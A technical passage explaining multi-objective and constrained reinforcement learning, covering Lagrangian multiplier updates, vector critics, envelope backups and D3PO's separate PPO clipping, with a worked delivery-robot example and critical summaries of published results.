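Training has to find the policy and the multiplier together. Each round has two updates:

1. Update the actor. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the combined reward r_speed + λr_energy. An actor-critic method does this with the advantage A_speed + λA_energy.
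2. Update the multiplier. Estimate the policy's energy return and set λ to max(0, λ + η(4 − J_energy)), where η is a small step size.

When there are several limits, each has its own multiplier, which rises while the policy breaks that limit and falls towards zero while the policy stays within it. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the limit has no effect on the actor until the policy breaks it again.

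The table follows the robot with η = 0.1 and an actor that finds the best policy in every round.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Energy return | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Fast | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Balanced | 7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Fast | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | Balanced | 7 | 0.3 |

From the third round on, the robot alternates between Balanced and Fast. The average over these rounds is (8.5, 4), which is exactly right. But whenever training stops, the operator is left with either Fast, which breaks the limit, or Balanced, which is slower than necessary. A smaller step size doesn't help. With η = 0.01, the multiplier λ settles into a cycle between 0.48 and 0.51, but the policy still switches completely each time λ crosses 0.5.

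### Multi-Preference Actor Critic

An early system that applied learned multipliers to a mixed set of preference signals came from Durugkar, Hausknecht and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Preference Actor Critic*. Their method, M-PAC, has one actor and several critics. Each preference k has a measure dₖ of how far the policy departs from it and a threshold lₖ for how much departure is acceptable. Training looks for the solution of

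min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0: average of [ −A(s, a) + Σₖ λₖ(dₖ − lₖ) ]

where A is the ordinary advantage for the task's reward. The signs are the reverse of the robot's because M-PAC minimises a loss. Durugkar and colleagues built it on A2C and tried four preferences. Three of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

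| Preference | Measure of departure | Threshold on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Keep exploring (entropy) | KL(π ‖ uniform choice of actions) | 1.5 |
| Change slowly (conservative updates) | KL(π ‖ a slowly updated copy of π) | 0.03 |
| Copy a reference policy (behaviour cloning) | KL(π ‖ a policy trained to predict the demonstrator's actions) | 0.1 |
| Imitate indirectly (GAIL) | −log π(a \| s) · A_GAIL(s, a) | 0.1 |

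Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent for making the two hard to distinguish. Of the four, only GAIL needs another learned value function, so "several critics" describes the other three only loosely. GAIL's measure can also be negative, so its threshold is harder to interpret as an allowed distance.

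A limit has an advantage over a fixed penalty because it need not affect training while the policy satisfies it. A2C's usual entropy bonus always pushes the policy towards randomness, while M-PAC's entropy limit has no effect until the policy becomes too predictable.

The first tests used Pendulum, a simulated task in which the agent swings a pendulum upright. A trained A2C agent supplied 10,000 demonstrations. Durugkar and colleagues averaged ten runs of each variant. Behaviour cloning and GAIL both led to good behaviour sooner than plain A2C did, and cloning helped most at the start. The multipliers for cloning and conservative updates rose quickly early on and then levelled off. GAIL's multiplier rose steadily and eventually exceeded cloning's, while the entropy multiplier stayed at zero.

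In a version without demonstrations, the entropy and conservative-update limits sped up learning, both separately and together. The entropy result is odd because the entropy multiplier stayed at zero. If it also stayed at zero when entropy was the only limit, the gain came from dropping A2C's permanent entropy bonus, not from the limit.

For *Ms. Pac-Man*, one non-expert player recorded six episodes. M-PAC used the episodes to clone the player's policy and to train GAIL. Over ten runs, it learned faster with the two resulting preferences than without them.

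The widest test used seven Atari games and no demonstrations, so only the entropy and conservative-update limits were active. Each agent trained for 10 million steps.

| Game | A2C | PPO | M-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 1,686 | 2,097 | 2,495 |
| *Beam Rider* | 3,032 | 1,590 | 3,157 |
| *Breakout* | 303 | 275 | 327 |
| *Pong* | 19.7 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,714 | 1,205 | 908 |
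| *Space Invaders* | 745 | 943 | 600 |
| *Q\*bert* | 5,879 | 14,293 | 3,769 |

M-PAC beat both baselines on three games, was about level on *Pong* and lost to both on three others, by a wide margin on *Q\*bert*. Durugkar and colleagues call the results preliminary and competitive. They tuned M-PAC with a rough parameter sweep, took the PPO scores from the original PPO paper and reported no spread between runs in the table, so a small lead, such as the 4% on *Beam Rider*, means little. The thresholds also deserved more attention. The KL divergence from a uniform choice among n actions can't exceed log n, which is 1.39 for the four actions in *Breakout*, so a threshold of 1.5 could never take effect there.

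These experiments show that an agent can learn its own multipliers for several signals. They provide less evidence about conflicting objectives, because two of the four preferences are general aids to learning and the other two encourage good play.

Durugkar and colleagues also report that if the limits contradict each other or are too tight, the multipliers can keep growing until the penalties far outweigh the reward. They occasionally saw this with human demonstrations on Atari. The robot would have the same problem if its main reward were for handling parcels gently, with limits of at least 8 on both speed and energy saving. The two returns never add up to more than 14, so no policy can meet both limits. Once both multipliers reached 100, gentle handling would have 1/201 of the total weight.

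Limits that are barely achievable can cause a milder version of the problem. Zeng and colleagues' bound on the correct multipliers is inversely proportional to the slack in Slater's condition, so halving the slack doubles the bound.

### Damping the oscillation

In real training the actor needs time to respond to a new multiplier, which makes the swings larger. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves available in each region. But at the correct multipliers every policy scores the same, and on either side of them the highest-scoring policy is a bad one. In one run, a multiplier passed its correct value at around rollout 382,000, but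 the policy switched only at around 390,000. The multiplier kept rising until then, so the agent broke the limits by more than it would have with an immediate switch.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) starts from an older analysis that treats the two updates as an oscillator. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it is still high when the policy comes back within the limit, and the policy overshoots. Damping comes from curvature in the reward and the limits. The robot has no damping because both of its returns are linear in the share of Fast deliveries. M-PAC's KL measures are curved, which should make them easier to control.

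Their remedy, taken from control engineering, is to make the multiplier respond to the current violation and its trend as well as the accumulated total, so it can start to fall before the policy overshoots. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes a problem with the accumulated total, which grows quickly if the limit is very tight and the starting policy is unsafe, and replaces it with a running average. But a running average returns to zero once the violations stop, so it can't hold the multiplier at the 0.5 that the robot needs. For example, if the multiplier equalled the average shortfall, the robot would settle at an energy saving of 3.5 instead of 4.

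Another remedy for the oscillation is to add the missing curvature, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does by penalizing the square of the violation. The paper addresses a harder problem, in which the agent must respect a limit in every state. A neural network outputs a separate multiplier for each state, which makes the oscillation worse.

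An entropy bonus also works, because each value of the multiplier then has a single best policy, which changes smoothly as the multiplier changes. Suppose the robot chooses between only Fast and Balanced, with a bonus of strength 1. It then picks Fast 65% of the time at λ = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 35% at 0.6, so the multiplier can settle at 0.5, where the robot mixes the two correctly. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a similar problem with two actions, where the best policy takes one of them 30% of the time. A standard method kept oscillating over 1,000 rounds, while the paper's method, which uses the entropy bonus and also pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero, converged.

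### Convergence guarantees

According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic ...* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023), Borkar proposed the first actor-critic algorithm for constrained problems in 2005 and proved that it eventually converges. More recent results bound how long convergence takes, but their guarantees differ.

| Source | What the guarantee covers | Cost of reaching error ε, ignoring logarithms |
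|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Average reward shortfall and violation over all policies visited | ε⁻⁶ samples |
| Panda and Bhatnagar | A point where small policy changes no longer improve the Lagrangian | ε⁻²·⁵ samples |
| Lu, Lin and colleagues | Reward and limits for the final policy | ε⁻³·⁵ policy-gradient evaluations |

The guarantee from Zeng and colleagues covers finite problems and applies to the average over training, which was correct in the robot's table. To use it, an operator would have to store every policy and draw one at random for each run. It requires on the order of a million samples for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01.

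Panda and Bhatnagar analyse an algorithm that updates its critic, actor and multiplier at different speeds. The critic learns fastest so it can keep up with the actor, and the multiplier learns slowest so the actor has time to respond. The lower sample count comes with a weaker result, since the policy may be only a local optimum and the theorem doesn't bound how far the policy breaks the limits. In three simulated robot tasks, both of their algorithms and a Q-learning baseline kept within the limits. The differences in average reward were small compared with the standard errors.

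The most useful guarantees cover the final policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes such a guarantee, along with support for several limits, as a main goal of the field. Lu, Lin and colleagues achieve both with one actor update per multiplier update, after a warm start. More actor updates per round lower the exponent towards 2. Their theory covers only finite tables and a simple linear class of policies, so none of these results applies to the deep networks in M-PAC.

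All these methods enforce limits on average returns, so the robot with the half-and-half mixture still saves too little energy on every delivery it runs with Fast.

### Recent uses

Learned multipliers are now standard in robotics, where a common baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with the two updates above. *LOCU* (2026) compares against it on walking robots with limits on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. A harder version of the task adds limits on speed, contact with hazards, and energy use, which was originally part of the reward. *ECO* (2026) also makes energy use a limit for a walking humanoid, and warns that combining it with other limits can restrict the robot too much for it to find a good gait. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a driving agent learns one multiplier for collision risk and another for how much its actions change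 when an adversary disturbs its observations.

The same updates work without a learned critic. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, estimates advantages by comparing several answers to the same prompt. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a version with one primary reward and a target level for each of the others. Each multiplier starts at zero and rises while the average reward on its objective is below target. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a multiplier to balance task reward against safety cost in a robot model that takes images and language as input.

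In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) describe a form in which the main reward's weight is 1 minus the sum of the multipliers, so the weight and the multipliers sum to one. This keeps the penalties from growing without bound, but limits that no policy can meet could still push the reward's weight towards zero.

### One policy for one set of limits

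These methods train one policy for one set of limits. If the robot's operator raises the limit from 4 to 6, the best returns move from (8.5, 4) to (7.5, 6), and the robot has to train again. Training for many limits produces separate policies spread along the front, which is how C-MORL uses constraints.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid retraining by giving the multipliers to the policy as an input. They train it on randomly drawn multipliers, so it is effectively a conditioned policy. The multiplier update then runs during deployment, and the agent switches behaviour whenever it falls behind on a limit. In one test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and it met these requirements in all 100 runs. The limits affect only the multiplier update, so an operator could change them without retraining. The approach suits long-running tasks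 because it meets the limits only on average over time.

A conditioned policy can also combine a free choice of weighting with a fixed limit. In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) train a hybrid-truck controller that takes a weighting of six objectives as input. Whatever the weighting, the battery must end each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge.

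The multiplier can become too small. During training, the policy samples its actions at random, and once these runs consistently met the limit, the multiplier decayed by 1% per update. The same policy could still miss the limit in the final evaluation, which had no randomness. Rownak and colleagues therefore set a minimum value for the multiplier. Their evidence for this fix is weak because they retrained only once per setting and the results varied widely with the size of the minimum.

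Rownak and colleagues' comparison with a conditioned version of PPO-Lagrangian, which had the same minimum, shows the gap between training and use more clearly. Both methods met the minimum in more than 99% of runs late in training. On a route outside the training set, with no randomness, their controller met it for an average of 26.7 of 32 weightings, compared with 5.1 for PPO-Lagrangian.

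## A critic that values each objective separately

An agent with several objectives can use a scalar critic, which predicts only the weighted return, or a vector critic, which predicts the return for each objective as a separate output. With a vector critic, the agent applies the weights only when the actor needs a single number.

In the delivery robot's corridor, the two forms give the same answer. The critic predicted speed returns of 6.0 for the old state and 6.5 for the new one. Suppose a second output predicts energy savings of 5.0 and 4.8, and the step earns rewards of 1.0 for speed and 0.2 for energy. With γ = 0.9, the estimated advantages are

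(1.0, 0.2) + 0.9 × (6.5, 4.8) − (6.0, 5.0) = (0.85, −0.48)

and equal weights combine them into 0.185. A scalar critic for equal weights would predict 5.5 and 5.65 and receive a reward of 0.6. Its estimate would be 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.65 − 5.5, which is also 0.185.

### What separate outputs change

This agreement is general. For a conditioned policy, exact action values satisfy a vector version of the Bellman equation:

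Q(s, a, w) = average of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′, w) ]

Here Q and r are vectors with one number per objective, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the policy draws there for weighting w. Taking the weighted sum of both sides gives

w · Q(s, a, w) = average of [ w · r + γ w · Q(s′, a′, w) ]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the single reward w · r. It has only one solution for a fixed policy, so the weighted sum of the exact per-objective values is the exact value for w · r. The two critics can differ only in how accurately a network learns their values, how far those values can be reused for other weightings, and how much can be learned from them about errors.

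Separate outputs don't seem to improve learning much by themselves. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) compares ordinary PPO with a version whose critic has one output per reward term. On 13 standard simulated robot tasks, the multi-output version scored 2.1% higher on average and improved on seven of them. On two custom tasks it scored 12% lower, so its overall gain was 0.2%. That version also split the actor's loss by objective, so the critic was not the only difference.

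In *Momba*, Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026) chose a scalar critic because the actor uses only the weighted value. A scalar critic also makes it practical to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, which they identify as a major source of Momba's gains on seven simulated control tasks. With 51 bins per return, the critic needs 51 probabilities for the weighted return but about 345 million for the joint distribution of five objectives.

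A vector critic makes errors easier to find. Suppose Balanced returns (7, 7) but the critic predicts (9, 5). At equal weights, the weighted prediction is correct because the two errors cancel. At a weight of 0.8 on speed, the weighted prediction is 8.2 instead of 7. An engineer who checks each output can spot the problem before the weights change.

The critic's outputs for the different objectives can share a network, as they do in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and in the PPO variant that de las Heras Molins and colleagues use. *PCHC* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, has a separate critic for each objective and one more for the main task. Separate networks need more computing resources with every added objective. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) replaced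 one actor-critic pair per objective with a single pair conditioned on preferences. This reduced the computing resources needed for training, and the new method matched or beat its predecessor on six robot tasks.

### Why the critic needs the weighting

A vector critic needs the weighting as an input even though its outputs are unweighted, because it predicts the policy's future rewards, and the policy acts differently at different weightings. At the start of a delivery, the correct prediction is (1, 10) at w = 0.2, where the robot acts like Frugal, and (10, 1) at w = 0.8, where it acts like Fast. Without the weighting as an input, a critic trained equally on both would predict (5.5, 5.5), which is wrong in both cases.

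In general, the critic needs every input that affects the policy's later actions. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also train a baseline agent in which neither the actor nor the critic receives the weighting. Its critic can still be accurate because the policy behaves the same way for every user.

### Relearning one transition under several weightings

Many actor-critic methods store transitions and train on them repeatedly. Each transition contains a state, an action, a reward vector and the next state, none of which depends on the weighting once the robot has taken the action. Only the critic's prediction of future rewards depends on it, so one transition can provide a training target for any weighting.

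Take the corridor transition with rewards (1.0, 0.2), and suppose the critic makes the following predictions for the next state.

| Weight on speed | Predicted future return | Target: reward + 0.9 × prediction | Weighted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 9) | (1.9, 8.3) | 7.02 |
| 0.5 | (6, 6) | (6.4, 5.6) | 6.00 |
| 0.8 | (9, 1) | (9.1, 1.1) | 7.50 |

This requires a critic that takes the action as an input, as in SAC. PPO's critic estimates the values of states only, and the stored action came from the policy for the original weighting. A scalar critic of action values could use the same records if the agent stores the reward vector, not just its weighted sum.

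Kubo and colleagues draw a new random weighting for each replayed transition. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) train on each transition under several weightings at once. They found that using more weightings improved coverage of the front.

Bonin and colleagues examine a scheme that relabels each episode with the trade-off it actually achieved. A simulated hopping robot that falls after a few dozen steps achieves much the same trade-off whatever the user requested. After many such episodes, the critic trains on a small cluster of weightings instead of the full range.

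### Borrowing values from other weightings

Unlike a scalar critic, a vector critic can take a return learned under one weighting and score it under another. Earlier in training, for example, the robot might have discovered fast driving at w = 0.7 but not yet at w = 0.8.

| Weighting given to the critic | Predicted future return | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 9) | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | (6, 6) | 6.0 |
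| 0.7 | (9, 1) | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | (6, 5) | 5.8 |

An ordinary update for w = 0.8 uses the last row, so its target is (1.0, 0.2) + 0.9 × (6, 5) = (6.4, 4.7). The envelope backup, which Yang and colleagues introduced, searches all the rows:

1. Draw a stored transition and a set of weightings.
2. Predict the return vector for every possible next action under every weighting in the set.
3. For each weighting w in the set, score all these vectors with w and keep the best one.
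4. Use the reward plus γ times that vector as the target for w.

For w = 0.8, the search selects (9, 1), and the target becomes (9.1, 1.1). A discovery at one weighting therefore improves the estimate at another. A scalar critic would predict the single number 6.6 at w = 0.7, which isn't enough to calculate the score of 7.4 at w = 0.8.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, each round of the backup multiplies the largest error in weighted value by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the error falls to a tenth of its original size within 22 rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover the separate returns. At w = 2/3, where Fast and Balanced tie, the backup can settle on either vector.

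The baseline was a conditioned network that used ordinary updates, and each result is an average of five runs. In a navigation task with six objectives and 64 optimal endpoints, the method scored 0.987 on a coverage measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.914 for the baseline. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.* with five objectives, its average utility was 321, compared with 163 for the baseline, though the standard deviations were large (147 and 78). The two methods differed little on *Deep Sea Treasure*, which both nearly solved.

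The search adds computation. With 32 weightings and four actions, the critic makes 128 vector predictions per transition, and the algorithm scores each one under all 32 weightings. Taking the maximum over many noisy predictions also tends to select one that is too high. If (9, 1) were an overestimate, the error would spread to every weighting that favours speed. The search as described also requires a short list of actions, which a robot with continuous motor commands doesn't have.

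#### Q-Pensieve

*Q-Pensieve* (Hung, Huang and colleagues, 2022) moved the search into the actor's update and extended it to earlier versions of the critic. It builds on SAC, so it handles continuous actions. The critic learns with ordinary updates, and the algorithm stores four copies of it from different points in training. To update the actor at weighting w, the algorithm evaluates an action with each stored critic at w and at four other random weightings. It then scores all these predictions with w and uses the one with the highest score.

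An old copy of the critic can help if the current one has led the actor into a poor strategy. To test this, Hung and colleagues trained ordinary SAC agents for 100,000 steps, then switched them to the new update, using critics stored from another agent. The switch helped the agents escape poor strategies at several weightings.

Q-Pensieve had the highest average utility on all ten test tasks and the highest hypervolume on nine. On the tenth, a simulated walker, a method that evolves a set of policies reached a higher hypervolume with three times as many steps. Hung and colleagues also trained 19 separate SAC agents, one per weighting, on two-objective robot tasks. One Q-Pensieve agent reached comparable or better returns with 1.5 million steps, against 28.5 million for all 19 together. Q-Pensieve needs memory for the extra networks and makes many more predictions per update. An overestimate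 in an old critic can also keep distorting the actor's updates until that copy leaves the store.

#### Generalised policy improvement

Generalised policy improvement does its search when the agent acts, and it needs the action values of several stored policies. Suppose the robot weights its objectives equally, has stored two policies, Fast and Frugal, and reaches a junction where Fast would accelerate and Frugal would coast.

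| Next action | Return if it then follows Fast | Return if it then follows Frugal | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | (6, 1) | (2, 4) | 3.5 |
| Coast | (5, 3) | (1, 6) | 4.0 |

Following either policy from the start would score 3.5, but coasting once and then driving like Fast scores 4.0, so the robot coasts. It repeats the search in the next state. With exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good for the current weighting as every stored policy, because the robot could always continue with whichever policy gave the best score.

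GPI-LS, an algorithm by Alegre and colleagues, uses this principle to decide which weightings to train on next. Štafa and colleagues call it the most sample-efficient algorithm in its class, but in their experiments it took more than 120 hours to run 300,000 steps, less than one step per second.

Štafa and colleagues treat GPI-LS as a current baseline and note that new algorithms in 2025 still used envelope updates. But several recent agents don't borrow values. Kubo and colleagues' critic, for example, uses only its current prediction for the weighting at hand. Momba does the same. It outperformed PGMORL, a leading method that trains separate policies, and most of the gain came from Momba's better network design. Its four baselines did not include the envelope backup or Q-Pensieve, so the comparison doesn't show whether borrowing would still help.

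### When the utility depends on the whole run

All of these methods rely on a weighted sum being able to pass through the Bellman equation, unlike a nonlinear utility. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason most research sticks to weighted sums.

Suppose the user cares about the expected utility of each run, where utility is the lower of the two undiscounted totals. Two robots reach the same junction, where a fast route adds (4, 0) to the totals and an efficient route adds (0, 4).

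| Collected so far | Total by fast route | Utility | Total by efficient route | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (9, 1) | 1 | (5, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 5) | (5, 5) | 5 | (1, 9) | 1 |

The robots should take opposite routes, but a critic whose only input is the junction gives both the same values. Adding the collected reward to the average future return doesn't fully solve the problem. If a third route added (8, 0) or (0, 8) with equal probability, its average would be (4, 4). For a robot that had collected (1, 1), the average total would have a utility of 5, but every actual run would end at (9, 1) or (1, 9), with a utility of 1.

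Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, avoided the problem by giving the policy the collected reward and weighting every action in a run by the run's final utility. This gives good and bad actions in the same run equal credit. Reymond and colleagues added a critic in an algorithm called MOCAC. As Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) describe it in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, the critic predicts a joint probability distribution over future return vectors, and the algorithm adds the collected reward to each possible vector, applies the utility and averages the results. An action's advantage is the change in this average from one step to the next. The number of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of objectives, which makes the method computationally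 demanding.

Peng, Pauwels and Baier's critic takes the state and the collected reward as inputs and predicts the expected final utility directly. This turns the task into a single-objective problem in which the collected reward is part of the state, every step before the last earns zero, and the last step earns the utility of the total. The Bellman equation then holds again, as in the extended version by Peng, Tian and Fain. On two small test problems, the new critic outperformed both MOCAC and Roijers and colleagues' method.

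A distribution over future returns is easier to reuse than predictions that apply to only one utility. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), which applies the idea to financial risk, points out that a critic that predicts this distribution can serve every preference. The critic needs the amount collected so far as an input only if the policy uses that amount, just as a conditioned critic needs the weighting because its policy uses it.

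### One vector critic for several agents

A vector critic can also coordinate a team. In *MOMA-AC*, Callaghan, Mason and Mannion (2025) split the joints of a simulated robot among several agents that share one reward vector. A central critic predicts the team's return on each objective from the weighting and every agent's observations and actions. Each agent chooses its actions from its own observations and the weighting, so the agents need the critic only during training.

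One version, MOMA-TD3, trains two critics to counter overestimation. For each target, it uses the whole vector from the critic with the lower weighted value. If the critics predict (6, 5) and (5, 7) at w = 0.8, their weighted values are 5.8 and 5.4, so the target uses (5, 7). Taking the minimum of each objective separately would give (5, 5), which neither critic predicted. The other version, MOMA-DDPG, has a single critic.

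Callaghan and colleagues ran each configuration ten times for 500,000 steps. Each "independent" agent learned its own conditioned policy without a central critic. The "separate" baseline used a central critic but trained a new set of policies for each fixed weighting. The table gives the average expected utility.

| Robot and number of agents | MOMA-TD3 | MOMA-DDPG | Independent | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
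| HalfCheetah, 1 | 1,589 | 1,157 | – | 962 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 1,967 | 724 | 1,095 | 887 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 | 1,638 | 108 | 576 | 1,162 |
| Hopper, 1 | 455 | 449 | – | 118 |
| Hopper, 3 | 447 | 767 | 102 | 158 |
| Walker, 1 | 302 | 198 | – | 113 |
| Walker, 2 | 446 | 417 | 196 | 149 |

MOMA-TD3 was significantly better than the separate policies in six of seven configurations and better than the independent agents in all four team configurations. Results varied widely between runs. For example, the standard deviation for the two-agent Walker was 338. None of the baselines used a conditioned scalar critic, so these comparisons don't show whether the separate outputs caused the gains.

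MOMA-DDPG, the single-critic version, did well on Hopper and Walker but fell below both baselines with six HalfCheetah agents. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this to overestimation. On Hopper, MOMA-DDPG's critic overestimated utility by 63 on average, while MOMA-TD3's estimates were about 4 too low. On HalfCheetah, MOMA-DDPG's average overestimate was 12,000, but the errors varied too much for this to be statistically significant. MOMA-TD3 also updates its actor less often and adds noise to the actions in its targets, so its second critic may not account for the whole difference.

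## Where in the actor's update the objectives are combined

A vector critic gives one advantage per objective, but each gradient step moves the actor's parameters in a single direction, so the algorithm has to take a weighted sum somewhere in the update. In PPO, it can combine the rewards, the advantages or the clipped losses. With exact critics and no rescaling, all three choices give the same gradient until clipping takes effect, but experiments still show large differences between them.

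### Three places for the weighted sum

Let L(A) be PPO's clipped objective, min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), for an action with advantage A and probability ratio ρ. Several objectives with weights wₖ can be combined in the following ways.

| Combine the | Critic | What the actor maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Predicts the weighted return | L(A), with A computed from the reward Σₖ wₖrₖ |
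| Advantages | Predicts each objective's return | L(Σₖ wₖAₖ) |
| Clipped losses | Predicts each objective's return | Σₖ wₖL(Aₖ) |

MOPPO, the multi-objective PPO that de las Heras Molins and colleagues use, combines advantages. *PROMO* (2026), a method for four-legged robots, uses a critic with separate outputs but weights both the rewards and the predicted values before computing a single advantage.

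With exact critics, combining rewards and combining advantages give the same result, as in the corridor, where both routes gave 0.185.

Combining clipped losses also gives the same gradient as long as ρ stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Clipping has no effect in that range, so L(A) is ρA, and the sum of wₖρAₖ equals ρ times the sum of wₖAₖ. At the first gradient step on each batch, every ratio ρ is 1, so all three versions start with the same update.

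### What separate clipping changes

Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 on speed and −2 on energy saving, the two objectives have equal weights, and ε is 0.2. If PPO combines the advantages before clipping, the result is 0, so the action's probability is never pushed up or down. The table shows the push on the probability ratio ρ when PPO clips each objective's loss separately.

| Ratio ρ | Push from speed | Push from energy saving | Total |
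|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

At a probability ratio of 1.3, the speed loss is clipped and contributes no gradient, while the energy loss still lowers the action's probability. At 0.7, the energy loss is clipped and the speed loss raises the probability. The ratio can move this far even though the action has no net advantage, because updates for other actions and states change the same network.

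In general, when the ratio is above the interval, only objectives with negative advantages contribute, and when it is below, only those with positive advantages do. Outside the interval, separate clipping can therefore only push the ratio back towards it. This keeps the new policy closer to the old one when the objectives' advantages for an action differ in sign, but makes no difference when they all have the same sign.

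### D3PO's case for weighting late

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, centres its method, D3PO, on clipping each objective separately. D3PO trains a preference-conditioned policy with a vector critic and applies the weights only after clipping. The paper calls this late-stage weighting, and uses "early scalarisation" for any method that combines the objectives before clipping, even if the method keeps separate advantages until then.

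The argument against combining the objectives early is that it destroys information. On simulated control tasks, Ambadkar and colleagues found that the gradients for two objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. They also found that, in several environments, 50% to 65% of the total advantage cancels when the algorithm adds up the objectives.

These figures describe real conflicts, but a large cancellation can be correct. In the corridor, the weighted advantages are 0.425 for speed and −0.24 for energy saving. Their magnitudes total 0.665 and their sum is 0.185, so 72% of the magnitude cancels. This sum is the correct advantage for a user who weights the objectives equally. Late weighting produces the same cancellation inside the clipping interval.

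Cancellation should also increase as training succeeds. When a policy is close to the best one for its weighting, no small change improves the weighted return, so the weighted gradients must add up to roughly zero. With two objectives, these gradients then point in opposite directions. Ambadkar and colleagues observed that the objectives often agreed early on, while the agent was learning basic skills, and conflicted more as it approached the Pareto front.

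Cancellation does make learning harder in one way, because errors in the separate advantages may not cancel when the advantages do. If the two corridor estimates had independent errors of about 0.3 each, the error in their average would be about 0.21, larger than the 0.185 the actor needs to detect. Moving the weights to the other side of the clipping step doesn't help with this.

In the paper's example, an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9 with equal weights, so its weighted advantage is +0.05. Once the probability ratio exceeds 1.2, combined clipping gives no gradient, while late weighting, which clips each objective separately, pushes the probability down with a strength of 0.45. Ambadkar and colleagues describe the missing gradient as a lost learning signal, but the weights slightly favour this action, and PPO is designed to stop raising a favoured action's probability at that point.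 Late weighting is better understood as extra caution about actions on which the objectives disagree. The action can still become more likely over time, because the downward push returns the ratio to the edge of the interval and the next batch starts again from 1.

#### The diversity term

D3PO also addresses a common failure of conditioned policies, in which the network ignores the weighting and behaves the same way for everyone. For each weighting w in the batch, the algorithm creates a nearby weighting w′ by adding a little noise. It then adds a penalty to the actor's loss:

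average of [ KL( π(· | s, w) ‖ π(· | s, w′) ) − α‖w − w′‖₁ ]²

The last part sums the absolute differences between the two weightings. The penalty is smallest when the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in weights, and α sets the proportion.

Some tasks do not need this proportional relationship. The delivery robot should act like Balanced at both w = 0.45 and w = 0.50, but with α = 1 the penalty's target is a KL divergence of 0.1 between the two. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the task's rewards to outweigh the penalty in such cases, and they give the penalty a coefficient of only 0.01.

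#### What the ablations support

To separate the effects of the components, Ambadkar and colleagues trained several versions for 1.5 million steps each, with five seeds per version. The table shows average hypervolume in units of 100,000. All versions except the last include the diversity term.

| Robot | Combine before clipping | Normalise each advantage, then combine | Full D3PO | D3PO without the diversity term |
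|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 | 2.32 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.86 |

Full D3PO did best on all three robots. The differences are about the size of the variation between runs on Hopper, but they are large on the humanoid, where both the version that combined the objectives early and the version without the diversity term collapsed to a single trade-off.

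The paper attributes most of the gain to separate clipping and less to normalisation. That matches the Ant results, where normalisation added 0.07 and separate clipping 0.31. On the humanoid, however, normalisation added slightly more than separate clipping (1.17 against 1.09). The critic may also have contributed, since the paper attributes the weak results of early combination to the need to learn accurate unweighted returns.

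The results were not sensitive to the diversity term's coefficient. On the humanoid, hypervolume stayed between 3.72 and 3.76 for coefficients from 0.01 to 1. α mattered more. Hypervolume fell to 2.50 at α = 0, where the penalty pulls all behaviours together, and was 3.20 at α = 10.

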